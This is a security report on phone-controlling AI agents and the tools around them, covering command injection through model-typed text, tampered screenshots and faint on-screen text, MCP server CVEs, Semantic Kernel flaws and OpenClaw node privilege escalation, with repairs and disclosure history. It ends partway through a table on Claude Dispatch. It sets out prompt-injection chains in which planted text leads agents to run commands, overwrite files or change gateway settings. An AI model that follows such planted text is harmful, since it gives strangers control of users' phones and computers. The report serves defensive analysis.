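The team measured whether models can read such text, but did not send a picture through a real messaging app or follow the attack through to a command, so this version of the attack is an inference from a measurement of one stage. GPT-4o read text reliably when the colour values changed by one step on a scale of 256, while AutoGLM's 9-billion-parameter model needed changes of up to 15. Messaging apps usually compress pictures, which could remove changes that small.

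There may be a simpler way to attack without the app. If a user asks the agent to forward a stranger's message to Alice, the agent has to type the stranger's words, and its program would pass them to the PC's shell even if the agent didn't mistake any of them for an instruction. Even an innocent message could cause trouble if it included a company name with an ampersand, which is a special character in common shells. This follows from the design, but none of the trials tested it.

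### Why Open-AutoGLM and MobA each resisted one attack

Open-AutoGLM was the only framework on which the researchers could not run a command on the PC. They attribute this to its use of Base64, an encoding that represents any text with letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. The encoded text contains nothing the shell could interpret as a command, whatever the attacker wrote. The keyboard app on the phone then decodes it.

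The Hacker News gives a different reason: Open-AutoGLM passes its commands to ADB as a list of separate arguments, so the text never goes through the PC's shell. The Open-AutoGLM code that Zhang and colleagues print does both.

Either would probably have been enough to protect the PC from typed text. The list also covers commands that do not involve typing, while the encoding also protects the phone, where a second shell reads what ADB delivers. But anyone can decode Base64, and Open-AutoGLM broadcasts the encoded text, so the input method that helped to protect the PC also allowed every app on the phone to read what the agent typed.

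MobA resisted the altered screenshots because it never stores them on the phone. It streams each image through ADB directly to the PC, so there is no file for another app to change and no gap in which to change it. (The researchers call MobA immune in one place and describe the attack as less feasible in another. For an attack on a stored file, "immune" seems right.)

This did not protect the PC that ran MobA. MobA still builds its commands as lines of text, and the attack succeeded in all 20 command trials. An attacker could presumably deliver the text through an overlay instead of the screenshot file, although the team demonstrated the full chain only against AppAgent. Open-AutoGLM, by contrast, started ADB safely but stored screenshots unsafely.

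AppAgent's current code shows why a partial repair is risky. The version that Zhang and colleagues print does not filter the model's text. The Hacker News found that the code on GitHub removes spaces and single quotation marks but leaves the characters that can separate commands. A filter works only if the programmer has thought of every special character in every shell that might read the text. Passing a list makes such a filter unnecessary on the PC.

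### The same flaw in other projects

The flaw also exists outside the five frameworks. MetaGPT, a framework for building systems of several agents, includes a component that operates Android phones. The GitHub user sebastiondev reported in *fix*, a proposed change to MetaGPT's code, that this component sends all of its more than 20 kinds of ADB command through one function that uses the PC's shell. The component removes spaces and quotation marks from typed text but lets other special characters through, much as AppAgent does.

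In a test, sebastiondev entered text through the component's typing function, and it created a file on the computer. After the repair, the same text no longer did. The test demonstrated only the last step of the attack, since the text did not come from a phone's screen and no model had to choose it.

The repair splits each command into a list and bypasses the PC's shell. Because every command goes through the same function, the repair changed only a few lines. sebastiondev expected the worst remaining outcome to be a malformed command that ADB rejects. That seems too optimistic, because ADB passes the text to the phone's shell, which could still run part of it. The repair should protect the PC, but text typed on the phone needs separate protection.

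JasonOA888's May 2026 proposal, *fix(security): prevent shell injection in ADB operator*, concerns the phone's shell. It would change a ByteDance component through which an agent controls a phone. To type text such as Chinese characters, the component placed the text inside a command for the phone. According to JasonOA888, an attacker who influenced that text could run any command on the phone that ADB permits. The proposal adds a function that marks special characters as ordinary text before the phone's shell reads them.

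JasonOA888 tested the repair but did not report an attack on a working agent, so the flaw is inferred from code. An attack that exploited it would also stay on the phone. It could still help a malicious app, because commands that arrive through ADB run outside the app's sandbox and can do things the app can't.

The Hacker News compares the five frameworks in the July study with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. In May 2026 Microsoft described two flaws in Semantic Kernel that could let a model's output reach a shell, and wrote in summary that "your LLM is not a security boundary". All six frameworks treat the model's output as if a trusted person had written it, although a stranger may have influenced it.

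### Repairs

The most important repair for the attack on the PC is to pass arguments as a list. Zhang and colleagues consider command injection on the PC entirely preventable this way, and Open-AutoGLM supports that view. Developers can make the change without modifying the model or predicting what an attacker will write.

Streaming screenshots prevents an app from altering them. If a framework must store the image first, the researchers suggest taking several screenshots in quick succession and comparing them. This seems weaker, since an app that can alter one file might alter the others. Streaming alone would have stopped the attack they demonstrated against AppAgent, but it would not have fixed the unsafe command line, and an attacker could have tried another way of getting text onto the screen.

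The remaining proposals deal mostly with attacks that stay on the phone:

- An agent can address keyboard text to one named app, or restrict the broadcast to apps signed with the same developer's key, so that other apps do not receive it.
- It can check which app is in front before and after each action, and compare it with a list of apps that the task should involve. This could expose a fake login page.
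- It can increase the contrast of screenshots before the model sees them, which may reveal faint text or wash it out. The researchers consider this a partial defence.
- It can mask the corners of the image, although they describe this as a workaround and see no straightforward software solution for text hidden there.

Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting shared memory and deleting temporary files to counter the accessibility attack. These measures do not address the attack, because an accessibility service gets the text from Android as the agent types it. Limiting the sensitive information typed through the agent, or checking which accessibility services are active, would be more relevant.

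They did not build or test any of these repairs. The evidence that the two most important repairs work comes from the frameworks that already had them and from sebastiondev's test on MetaGPT. A prompt that asks the user to confirm sensitive actions is less reliable, because in Open-AutoGLM the model decides when to show it and the attacker can influence the model.

### What the maintainers have done

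Before submitting the paper, the team contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba. The affected programs are open-source research projects, which the companies' security response centres do not clearly cover. The projects' GitHub pages also had no private channel for reporting flaws, so the researchers used public contact details and outside reporting services. They followed a 90-day disclosure period where they could.

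Zidong Zhang told The Hacker News that the team had emailed the maintainers privately before publishing and had received no reply. The Hacker News then looked for the predictable screenshot files, the unsafe use of the shell and the open broadcasts in the main versions of the five frameworks. On 17 July 2026, each weakness was still present in the frameworks where the study had reported it. None of the flaws had a CVE number, which security teams use to track a known vulnerability. Zhang also said there was no evidence that anyone had used the techniques outside a controlled setting.

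MetaGPT's maintainers did not answer within 14 days either. A second GitHub user then said that the proposal was being closed as inactive, but that the finding and the fix were still valid. Microsoft, by contrast, responded to the flaws in Semantic Kernel by issuing two CVE numbers and a corrected release, which gave users identifiers to look up and a version to install.

As of early October 2026, no reply from the maintainers of the five phone-agent frameworks and no CVE number for these flaws had been made public. Developers may have changed their code since July without announcing it. No official notice identifies a safe version, so anyone who runs one of these agents would have to check how their own copy starts ADB.

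## Tool servers that let desktop assistants operate Android phones

A user who already has a desktop agent can connect it to a phone through an MCP server, without installing a separate phone agent. Several of these servers have had the same flaw as AppAgent, in which the PC's shell runs text supplied by a model. Unlike the flaws in the phone-agent frameworks, these have CVE numbers and public fixes. The published tests begin at the server or at the model's prompt, so none covers the full path from text on a phone's screen, through one of these servers, to a command on the computer.

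### How a tool call becomes an ADB command

An MCP server sends the agent's program a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. The program adds this list to the model's prompt. To use a tool, the model returns the tool's name and a value for each input, and the program forwards the request to the server. The server, which usually runs on the same computer as the program, builds an ADB command from those values, runs it and returns the result to the model.

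These servers provide most of the tools a phone agent needs. npm's *adb-mcp* page describes a server that can take screenshots and perform the usual ADB functions, including running shell commands on the phone. A similar server, mobile-mcp, also controls iPhones. Glama's *Mobile Next* page lists it as compatible with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and GitHub Copilot.

If the user asks a desktop agent to reply to a message from Alice, the model calls a tool that reads the phone's screen and returns the conversation. A stranger's text can therefore enter the prompt of an agent that may also have access to the computer's files and command line.

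Several phones can be connected to one computer, so many of these tools have a field for the device name. The model normally fills it with a serial number from the server's list of phones, but the field can hold any text. If the server inserts that text into a shell command on the PC, the field is open to command injection.

### The device name in adb-mcp

Liran Tal disclosed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-59834, in adb-mcp in September 2025. His advisory, in CIRCL's *GHSA-54J7-GRVR-9XWG* (2025), traces it to a tool called inspect_ui, which gets a description of the elements on the phone's screen. The tool runs three ADB commands, which write the description to a file on the phone, copy the file to the computer, and delete the phone's copy.

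The server built each command as a single line that included the device name, then passed it to exec, a function in Node.js (software that runs JavaScript outside a browser) that starts the computer's shell. The tool's definition required only that the device name be text. Tal's explanation covers only the device name. In the code he prints, however, the model can also choose where the phone stores the file, and that value goes into the same lines.

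To exploit the flaw, an attacker would have to get the model to put a command in the field for the phone's name. This would be a stranger mistake than the one in the attack on AppAgent. Typing a message was part of the user's task in that attack, but the phone's name has no reason to change during a task. A current model might well refuse, but nobody has published a test of this on adb-mcp. The demonstration that Tal cites used prompt injection in the code editor Cursor to attack a different server with a similar flaw.

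He recommends execFile, a Node.js function that takes the program and its arguments separately, the same fix that protects a phone agent's controlling PC. He also recommends placing a marker that ends the list of options before any value not meant to be an option. Without the marker, ADB could treat the value as one of its own options, even when no shell is used.

The developer fixed the source code, but users who installed the published package did not necessarily get the fix. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting adb-mcp package, versions* (2025) reported that the fix was in the main code but not yet published. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2025-59834* (2025) still listed no solution for the package.

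### Why similar flaws scored 9.8 and 1.9

Two more Android servers received CVE numbers for command injection in August 2026. In android-mcp-server, the affected values include the names of the device, an app and a permission, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-19978*. The project doesn't number its releases, so users have to check whether their copy contains the patch. The flaw in claude-in-mobile is in the code that communicates with ADB. OSV's *CVE-2026-81562* (2026) lists version 3.10.2 as affected and 3.10.3 as fixed, but does not identify the tool or the value involved.

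Going by their published severity scores, these flaws look far less dangerous than the one in adb-mcp. MITRE's *Command Injection in adb-mcp MCP Server* (2025), the official record for the adb-mcp flaw, lists a score of 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while NVD and OSV list 1.9 for the two newer flaws.

Part of the gap between 9.8 and 1.9 comes from the use of different CVSS versions. The 9.8 is a version 3.1 base score, which rates only the flaw itself. The 1.9 is a version 4.0 score that also accounts for how far exploitation has progressed, here to a published proof of concept. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-81562* (2026) gives 4.8 for the same ratings, apparently because it leaves out this adjustment. Under version 3.1, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19978* (2026) gives android-mcp-server 5.3, and *CVE-2026-81562* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute,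 gives claude-in-mobile the same score. When all the scores use version 3.1, the difference is 4.5 points rather than about 8.

The rest comes from different assumptions about the attacker. GitHub, which scored adb-mcp, assumed that an attacker could do serious damage over a network without an account. VulDB, a vulnerability database that scored the other two, assumed an attacker who already had some access to the computer and could do only limited damage.

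GitHub's assumptions fit planted text better, because the text can come from a stranger and the command runs with the server's permissions, which are normally those of the user's account. However, someone has to give the agent a task during which it reads the text, whereas GitHub assumed that the attack needs no action by the user. Changing that rating would lower GitHub's score from 9.8 to 8.8. Neither organisation's score reflects how often a model would pass on the attacker's text, which nobody has measured for these servers.

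### Choosing where a screenshot goes

mobile-mcp had a path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-33989, that put the computer at risk without any command injection. One of its tools saves a screenshot of the phone to a file on the computer, at a location the model chooses. Before version 0.0.49, the server accepted any location, so a hidden instruction in a document or web page could have led the model to overwrite a file outside the project's folder. The tool that records video of the screen had the same flaw.

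The advisory reprinted in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-33989* (2026) gives two examples of files that an attacker might overwrite with the screenshot tool: one that a shell runs when it starts, and a list of keys that allow remote login. The attacker can choose where the tool saves its image but can't simply replace the image's contents with commands or a key. The advisory lists the impact as a broken shell, whereas an attacker who could write their own text to either file could probably take over the user's account.

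Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28584* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a test program called the tool directly, without a model, and made the server write files to arbitrary locations outside the intended folder. The test did not confirm that an attacker could run a command this way.

The severity scores also differ here. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33989* (2026) lists 8.1 from GitHub and 6.5 from NVD, which counted no loss of availability, meaning the system would remain usable. GitHub's score seems easier to defend, since a user whose shell no longer starts has lost the use of something important.

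### From the computer to the phone

A second flaw in mobile-mcp, CVE-2026-35394, could let an attack pass from the computer to the phone. Android uses messages called intents to ask apps to do things, such as show a web page or prepare a phone call. The server's tool for opening web addresses passed any address to Android's intent system without checking its type. According to GCVE's advisory *GHSA-5QHV-X9J4-C3VM* (2026), a malicious document or website read by the agent could therefore trigger actions on the connected phone.

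The advisory reports two tests. In one, which the reporters confirmed on a Google Pixel 7a, the phone displayed its hardware identification number. In the other, the messaging app opened with a draft message, and an agent that controls the phone could presumably send it. The advisory also lists calls to premium-rate numbers, access to contacts and, on some devices, codes that reset the phone, but it gives no test results for these.

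Both tests sent the request directly to the server, so it is an inference, not a test result, that a malicious document could get a model to send it. Version 0.0.50 accepts only ordinary web addresses unless the user changes a setting.

An attack from the computer to the phone doesn't need a flaw like this one, because ADB is designed to give a computer control of a phone. An attacker can instead persuade the model to misuse adb-mcp's tool for running shell commands on the phone. A different project with the same name, FlashZ's *adb-mcp*, turns off its unrestricted shell tool by default. This limits what a misled model can do, but the project's other tools still let it launch apps, tap buttons and copy files.

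An attack could also return to the computer. Even the repaired version of mobile-mcp can open a web page on the phone, and the agent may read the page when it next looks at the screen. An attacker could put further instructions on that page. The design allows this, but nobody has reported testing it.

### Model output that becomes code in Semantic Kernel

Tests of Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework, which is not a phone tool, included the step that the tests of mobile-mcp left out. Microsoft (2026) built a hotel-finding agent with the framework and gave it a malicious prompt. The model called the search tool with text from the prompt, and Calculator opened on the computer running the agent. This demonstrated the attack from the prompt to the computer, although the text did not come from a phone.

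The flaw behind it, CVE-2026-26030, was in the filter that selected hotels by city. The framework inserted the city name into a line of Python code and ran the line. The developers had tried to prevent abuse by blocking names that malicious code might use, but their list was incomplete. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package permits only a small set of safe operations and functions, and also checks for forbidden names.

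An agent was vulnerable only if its search tool used a particular in-memory data store with the default settings. Even so, the flaw has the maximum score of 10 in its official record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026).

The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, resembles the screenshot problem in mobile-mcp but is more dangerous. Semantic Kernel can run code in an isolated environment in the cloud, and a helper function copies files from there to the computer. In the version for Microsoft's .NET platform, a developer accidentally made this function available to the model as a tool, without restricting where it could save files.

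An attacker could therefore have used the model to create a script in the isolated environment and copy it to a folder whose contents Windows runs at sign-in. The attacker could choose the file's contents as well as its location, unlike with mobile-mcp, so the flaw could lead to commands running on the computer. Microsoft explains each step of this chain but reports no test result comparable to the one with Calculator. Version 1.71.0 removes the function from the model's tools and adds a check on file locations for developers who call it themselves.

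Microsoft recommends treating every value a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. In adb-mcp, that includes the name of the user's phone, because the model fills in that field.

In June 2026, Microsoft described another exploit chain, in AutoGen Studio, an interface for prototyping agents. It begins with untrusted web content, so it is closer to how an outsider would attack, but it doesn't involve a phone either.

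### What a vulnerability record proves

The CVE record for adb-mcp, which identifies a flaw in particular versions of the program, is good evidence that a value supplied through a tool call can reach the PC's shell. According to the record, a proof of concept also exists, but a developer can write one by calling the tool directly, without a model, a phone or a malicious message.

To complete the attack, an attacker would have to get text onto the phone's screen, have a tool return it to the model, and persuade the model to put a command in the vulnerable field. The server returns screen text by design. In experiments on phone agents, models often followed planted instructions, but these were for ordinary actions on the phone, such as looking up a build number. The success rates may not hold for a request to change the device name.

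OpenCVE does not list the android-mcp-server flaw as known to have been exploited, and Etecs' *Mobile Mcp* lists no known exploitation of either mobile-mcp flaw. This is only weak evidence that no one has exploited these flaws, because attacks on small developer tools could easily go unnoticed.

Some desktop agents, such as Claude Code, can already run commands, so an attacker who plants an instruction to run one wouldn't need a flaw in the server. A flaw matters most when the agent has no command-line tool or asks the user before running a command. The user may have approved inspect_ui once, believing that it only reads the phone's screen, but on a vulnerable server that approval would also cover commands on the computer.

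## Phones paired with an OpenClaw gateway

A tool server lets a desktop agent control a phone through ADB, whereas the personal assistant OpenClaw has a phone app that opens a connection to the gateway on the user's computer. Both the phone and the gateway can send requests over this connection. Between February and May 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed six flaws in how the gateway treated connected devices. One of them, CVE-2026-41378, let a device with narrow permissions start an agent run with much wider ones.

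### Where the model runs

According to OpenClaw's *Nodes*, the gateway receives messages, runs the model and directs its tool calls, while a node is a peripheral that carries out functions on request. The gateway must run on macOS, Linux or Windows. OpenClaw's *Android app* says the gateway cannot run on the phone, and OpenClaw's *iOS app* says it must run on another device.

The agent in this setup is a desktop agent that can use the paired phone's data and functions. The phone is not a phone agent, because no model on it reads the screen and decides where to tap.

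Suppose the user opens the phone app and asks OpenClaw to text Alice. The app sends the request to the gateway, where the model chooses the function for sending a text message. The gateway then sends the phone a command to run that function. An Android phone can do this if its owner has granted the permission. It can also let the agent search text messages, contacts and the call log, read notifications, and fetch recent photos. An iPhone can supply its location, camera images, screen snapshots and, if the owner opts in, a daily health summary.

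OpenClaw can run shell commands on Macs and on "headless" nodes, which are computers that run its node program without a graphical interface, but not on phones. An attacker who starts from a phone and wants to run a command therefore has to get it to the gateway's computer or to another computer paired with the gateway.

OpenClaw's Android instructions also describe a way to control the phone from a Mac. The program scrcpy shows the phone's screen in a window and sends keyboard and mouse input back through ADB, and a screen-automation tool on the Mac can operate that window. As in the arrangement with a controlling PC, a computer controls the phone, but this method is separate from the node connection and requires USB debugging.

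### Operators and nodes

Every connection to the gateway has one of two roles. An operator connection controls the system, for example by sending the agent a message or changing its settings. A node connection offers a device's functions. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* explains that methods meant for operators require the operator role, so a node can't call them directly.

Scopes divide an operator's authority further. The read scope covers status, logs and past conversations. The write scope adds sending messages, invoking tools and passing commands to nodes. The admin scope includes all the others and allows changes to the gateway's configuration.

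The phone apps use two connections at once, an operator connection for chat and a node connection for the phone's functions. When an owner uses a standard setup code to pair a phone over an encrypted connection, the app gets full operator access by default. The owner can choose limited access instead, and the app gets limited access automatically if the pairing uses an unencrypted connection on the home network.

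The iPhone's Share extension, which sends a photo or link from another app to the agent, has its own credential with only the node role. An attacker who stole that credential could act only as a node, while one who took over the main app could usually act as an operator as well.

### Pairing and command approval

OpenClaw's *Node pairing* describes two layers of approval for a new node. Device pairing allows the node to connect, and capability approval covers the functions it offers. Approving a node that can run shell commands requires the admin scope. The gateway also has a policy on which functions each kind of device may offer, so it can reject a function even after the owner has approved the node.

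The gateway approves some pairing requests automatically. By default, it accepts programs on its own computer, and it accepts another computer if it can log in there over SSH, a remote login protocol, and confirm that the device's key matches the one in the request.

A different setting determines whether the agent must ask before running a shell command. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent with a single owner runs commands on the gateway and its nodes without a prompt by default, which OpenClaw describes as an intentional choice about the user experience. An owner who turns prompts on can answer them from an iPhone that has full access, so whoever controls the phone may be able to approve commands.

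### How a node gained the agent's authority

Nodes also send events to the gateway. Some report the state of a device, while others ask the gateway to start an agent run. In CVE-2026-41378, the gateway accepted such a request from a paired node and gave the run more tools than the node could use through its own requests. OSV's *GHSA-gjm7-hw8f-73rq* (2026) lists every version up to 2026.3.28 as affected. The threat-intelligence company VulnCheck says in *Privilege Escalation to Remote Code Execution via Unrestricted node.event Agent Dispatch* that the flaw could allow code to be run on the gateway.

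The node had permission to send events, and the agent had permission to use a shell because it worked for the owner, so both checks could work correctly and pass. But the gateway did not check whether that node should be able to use a shell on the gateway's computer.

This is a confused deputy problem in which the agent is the deputy. If the agent can perform a set of actions *A* and the node may request a smaller set *N*, a run started by the node should be limited to the actions in both sets, *A* ∩ *N*. In the vulnerable versions, the run could perform actions outside *N*.

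The problem is harder to avoid with an agent than with a conventional program, which can offer a device a few fixed operations and check each one. An agent accepts a request in ordinary language and may choose a series of tools to complete it, so the gateway can't reliably tell from the request what the agent will do. The gateway has to restrict the tools before the run starts, or check that whoever made the request is authorized to make each tool call.

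The attacker's text arrives as a task, so the attack would not depend on the model mistaking information for an instruction. The model could still refuse, but OpenClaw agents routinely run commands, and by default nobody has to approve them. The maintainers confirmed the excess tool access in version 2026.3.28. Neither OSV's record nor VulnCheck's describes a test that followed an attack from a node's event to a command on the gateway, so the last part of the attack is inferred from the agent's known abilities.

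The security group AntAISecurityLab reported the flaw. The maintainers changed the code on 30 March 2026, and version 2026.3.31 was the first stable release with the fix. OpenClaw says the fix stops node events from gaining access to tools on the host (the gateway's computer) beyond what the node's trust boundary permits. Its description doesn't specify which tools a run started by such an event may still use.

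Nodes can still start agent runs after the fix. The Share extension does so with its node credential, and it marks a message as sent once the gateway has accepted it for the agent. Preventing nodes from starting runs would have been safer, but it would also have broken this ordinary feature.

### Whether "critical" was overstated

The maintainers accepted the report but wrote that "critical is overstated because a trusted paired node foothold is already required". They rated the flaw high instead.

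The published scores support them. OSV lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8, below the 9.0 at which critical begins. The score would be 9.8, the same as GitHub assigned to adb-mcp, if the attack did not require a node credential. Under version 4.0, OSV lists 8.7 and VulnCheck gives 7.7. They differ only because VulnCheck also counted a special condition that must exist before the attack.

The reply is right that the flaw is hard to reach, since a stranger on the internet would first need to gain control of a paired node or its credential to exploit it. It is a weaker answer to concerns about the damage that follows. An owner might trust a phone to supply photographs without wanting it to run commands on the computer, and the node role exists to keep these permissions separate.

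OpenClaw's trust model supports this reading. It places the gateway and its nodes in one trust domain, but it gives them different roles and describes a node's actions after pairing as trusted on that node. Letting the node use the gateway's shell would extend that trust considerably. The flaw gives this access to an attacker who controls a node but not the gateway, so a "high" rating seems right even though paired nodes are trusted.

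### Five related flaws

The other five flaws involved different checks on the same connection. Two of them predate the fix for CVE-2026-41378.

GitLab's *GHSA-rv2q-f2h5-6xmg* (2026) describes a flaw in which the gateway accepted its shared token without checking that the connection came from a particular paired device. A program that knew the token could connect as a node, then send events that started agent requests or supplied voice transcripts.

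This flaw scored only 5.4, with limited damage to confidentiality and integrity. That looks low, because the affected versions still had the excess tool access of CVE-2026-41378. The score could make sense if the evaluators assumed that anyone with the shared token already had considerable access to the gateway, but the advisory doesn't include their reasoning.

In GitLab's *GHSA-r65x-2hqr-j5hf* (2026), a device with a genuine identity could misreport its platform when it reconnected to the gateway, because its cryptographic signature did not cover that information. The gateway used the reported platform to decide which functions the device could offer. A phone that claimed to be a Mac might have become eligible for functions that the policy reserves for computers. This example is an inference, since the advisory covers nodes in general.

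CVE-2026-41352 allowed a device that had passed only the first of the two approvals to offer functions to the gateway. According to OSV's *GHSA-xj9w-5r6q-x6v4* (2026), the maintainers considered the flaw real but thought a severity rating of "high" was sufficient because the attacker needed a paired device. They fixed it in the same release as CVE-2026-41378. Since then, the gateway has blocked all of a node's functions until the owner approves them, and it discards waiting commands rather than running them after approval.

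The advisory's title mentions running code on the host, but its explanation covers only the exposed functions. A function that a node offers normally runs on that node, which the attacker already controls. The attacker could still return false results to the agent, or receive commands the owner meant for another machine. To reach the gateway's shell, the attacker would need a further step that the advisory does not explain.

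A node that the owner had approved could also reconnect with a longer list of functions, including ones that run commands, without a new approval from an administrator. OSV's *GHSA-5wj5-87vq-39xm* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-42432. OpenClaw's pairing rules already required a new request when a device asked for a broader role or broader scopes, according to the protocol documentation. The flaw let a device add functions without an equivalent check.

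The last flaw, CVE-2026-53816, involved the events a node sends to report the progress of a command the gateway has asked it to run. The affected versions did not check that a report belonged to an authorised command, so a node could send one without a matching request. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, an advisory republished by a security company, explains that the forged report could direct the agent's session to a part of the program with capabilities the node should not have had. The maintainers had already restricted agent requests, but this flaw was another way to gain excess authority through an event.

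The versions and scores below come from the advisories. The scores use CVSS 3.1, except that the score for CVE-2026-42432 uses CVSS 4.0 and Corgea does not state the CVSS version for CVE-2026-53816.

| Flaw | What the gateway failed to check | Fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-rv2q-f2h5-6xmg | Whether the connection came from a paired device | 2026.2.22 | 5.4 |
| GHSA-r65x-2hqr-j5hf | Whether the device's description of itself was genuine | 2026.2.26 | 8.0 |
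| CVE-2026-41378 | Whether the node had the authority that its agent run would use | 2026.3.31 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-41352 | Whether the owner had approved the node's functions | 2026.3.31 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-42432 | Whether a reconnecting node had added functions | 2026.4.8 | 7.3 |
| CVE-2026-53816 | Whether a reported result belonged to an authorised command | 2026.5.18 | 7.2 |

Updating to version 2026.3.31 fixes the first four flaws in the table but not CVE-2026-42432 or CVE-2026-53816. Version 2026.5.18 is the first to fix all six.

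The maintainers have since simplified the pairing system. The gateway used to keep a separate store of approved nodes, each with its own token. It now keeps both approvals on one record for each device, and version 2026.7 removed the old methods for requesting and verifying node pairing. This removes one way for two records to conflict over what a device may do, but it doesn't prove that the checks are complete.

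None of these advisories mentions an attack on a real user, though an owner might not recognise an unwanted agent run as an attack. Corgea's advisory recommends updating the gateway and also removing and re-pairing any node that an attacker may have compromised.

### From a compromised phone to a compromised node

The advisories refer to nodes, and none describes an attack that began on a phone, so applying them to phones is an inference. It holds only if the owner has paired the phone with a vulnerable gateway and an attacker can send messages through the phone's node connection or steal its credential.

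A malicious app on the phone would not normally be enough to reach the gateway. Android's sandbox prevents one app from reading another's private data, and the iPhone app keeps its pairing token in the Keychain, the system's protected store for credentials. The attacker would probably also need a flaw in the operating system or the OpenClaw app. The malicious app in the attack on AppAgent had no such flaw to exploit, so it could not have reached a gateway this way.

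Few phones were probably at risk when the maintainers fixed CVE-2026-41378. OpenClaw's *Android App* (2025) stated in a note dated 20 March 2026 that the app had not been publicly released, so users had to build it from source. Before the iPhone app's release, OpenClaw described it as an internal preview. Both apps are now in the official stores, so phones are more important as nodes than they were when researchers found most of these flaws.

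An attacker who fully controlled the current app might not need a flaw in the node connection. With the default full access, the app can use its operator connection to send the agent instructions, invoke tools and change the gateway's configuration. If the owner had turned on approval prompts for shell commands, the attacker could try to approve the commands through the same connection. This follows from the permissions in OpenClaw's documentation, but nobody appears to have published a test of it.

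The node flaws therefore matter most when an attacker has a node credential but no operator credential, as with the Share extension or a separate computer that serves only as a node. If an attacker has taken over the whole app on a phone with full access, restricting the node connection does little to contain them.

An attacker may also be able to use the operator connection without stealing its credential. If the owner runs a phone agent on the same phone, planted text could lead that agent to open the OpenClaw app and type a request. The gateway would receive the request through the owner's connection, with the owner's authority. Android's sandbox would not prevent this, because the agent would operate the app through its screen. The experiments on phone agents show that models sometimes follow planted instructions, but none included OpenClaw, so the complete attack remains an inference.

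### Text that an uncompromised phone passes on

A stranger may be able to influence the gateway's agent through a phone that works as intended. When the user asks OpenClaw to summarise the day's notifications, the phone sends them to the gateway, and their text enters the model's prompt. If one of them shows a stranger's message, that text could include an instruction. Text messages, calendar entries, contacts and photographs that the agent requests could carry instructions in the same way.

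This attack differs from CVE-2026-41378 because the user, not the node, starts the run, so limits on runs started by nodes do not apply. The agent can legitimately use all the tools available for the user's task, including the shell if the owner has allowed it. The attack would depend on the model following the planted text, as does an attack on a phone agent through an on-screen message.

The fix in version 2026.3.31 may help when an incoming notification starts the run by itself. OpenClaw warns that notification-driven flows may need adjustment if they relied on broader tool access. This implies that, before the fix, text from a notification could in some setups have reached an agent with more authority than the phone. An attack by this route would have needed neither a compromised phone nor a request from the user at that moment, though OpenClaw reports no such attack.

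Unlike the flaws with advisories, prompt injection alone does not count as a vulnerability under OpenClaw's security policy. The attack must also bypass a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This is a reasonable rule for sorting bug reports, since no software update can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text. But an owner could install every fix and still have an agent that reads messages from strangers and can run commands without asking.

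OpenClaw acknowledges the danger and advises owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to design the system to limit the damage. By default, however, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval, which makes that advice harder to follow. In the notification example, the model's judgement is then the main protection, unless the owner has restricted the agent's tools or put it in a sandbox.

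OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* describes a related flaw in a tool that let the agent change the gateway's configuration. The maintainers had blocked changes to a list of sensitive settings, but they did not update the list to cover all the settings they added later. A model influenced by planted text could therefore have changed settings that affect how the gateway runs commands or forwards credentials, and the changes would have remained after the conversation ended.

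## Sending tasks from a phone to Claude on a desktop

With Dispatch, a user types a task into the Claude app on a phone, and Claude carries it out on the user's desktop computer. Dispatch resembles the chat connection in OpenClaw's phone app, except that messages pass through Anthropic's servers instead of going to a gateway that the user runs. Nobody has published an attack that went through Dispatch. The closest demonstration started from a hijacked Claude account and reached the computer through settings that Claude synchronises between devices.

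### What the phone sends and where the work runs

Anthropic's *Release notes* date the launch of Dispatch to 17 March 2026, for Pro and Max subscribers. Dispatch keeps a single conversation that users can reach from their phone or desktop. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Claude chooses the kind of session for each task, using Claude Code for software development and Cowork, an agent for office work, for most other things. It then reports the outcome in the conversation instead of showing every step.

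In March 2026, the security company Pluto Security examined the macOS app's code and logs to trace how a message travels. The phone sends the text to Anthropic's servers, and the desktop app collects it from there. A permanent parent agent on the computer receives the message and starts a child agent to do the work. Child agents can't read each other's transcripts or start further agents, which limits the damage if one is misled. The result returns to the phone through Anthropic's servers.

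The phone therefore contributes only text, although Anthropic refers to a "mobile AI agent" in its warning about Dispatch.

The computer must be awake with the Claude app open. When a Cowork session runs on the computer, commands and code run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the real one. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that reading and writing files, fetching web pages and running the MCP servers in plugins all happen outside the virtual machine, under a permission system. This description covers Cowork, so the Claude Code sessions that Dispatch can also start may not run inside the same virtual machine.

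Anthropic first offered Dispatch as a beta to Pro and Max subscribers, but since March it has closed Dispatch to new users. Existing users can keep it for now. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans to its own servers, according to its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Dispatch still runs its tasks on the desktop, according to its help page. Anthropic doesn't explain how this fits with the move to the cloud. Perhaps an existing Dispatch conversation counts as a task that began before the change.

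For everyone else, a new task typed on the phone now has less access to the computer. A cloud session can reach the user's local folders only while the desktop app is open, and only if the session started on the desktop or is a scheduled task. An attacker who controls the phone might still reach those folders, because the phone app can continue a session started on the desktop and create scheduled tasks. Anthropic doesn't say whether a scheduled task created on a phone gets the same folder access as one created on the desktop.

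### What Claude can reach and when it asks

Dispatch uses whatever access the user has already given Cowork, including local folders, plugins, and connectors to services such as Slack, email and Google Drive. If the user turns on computer use, available in Dispatch since 23 March 2026, Claude can also take screenshots and operate the computer's apps by clicking and typing. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the apps it operates this way.

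Claude asks for approval at several points:

| What Claude is about to do | Whether it asks |
|---|---|
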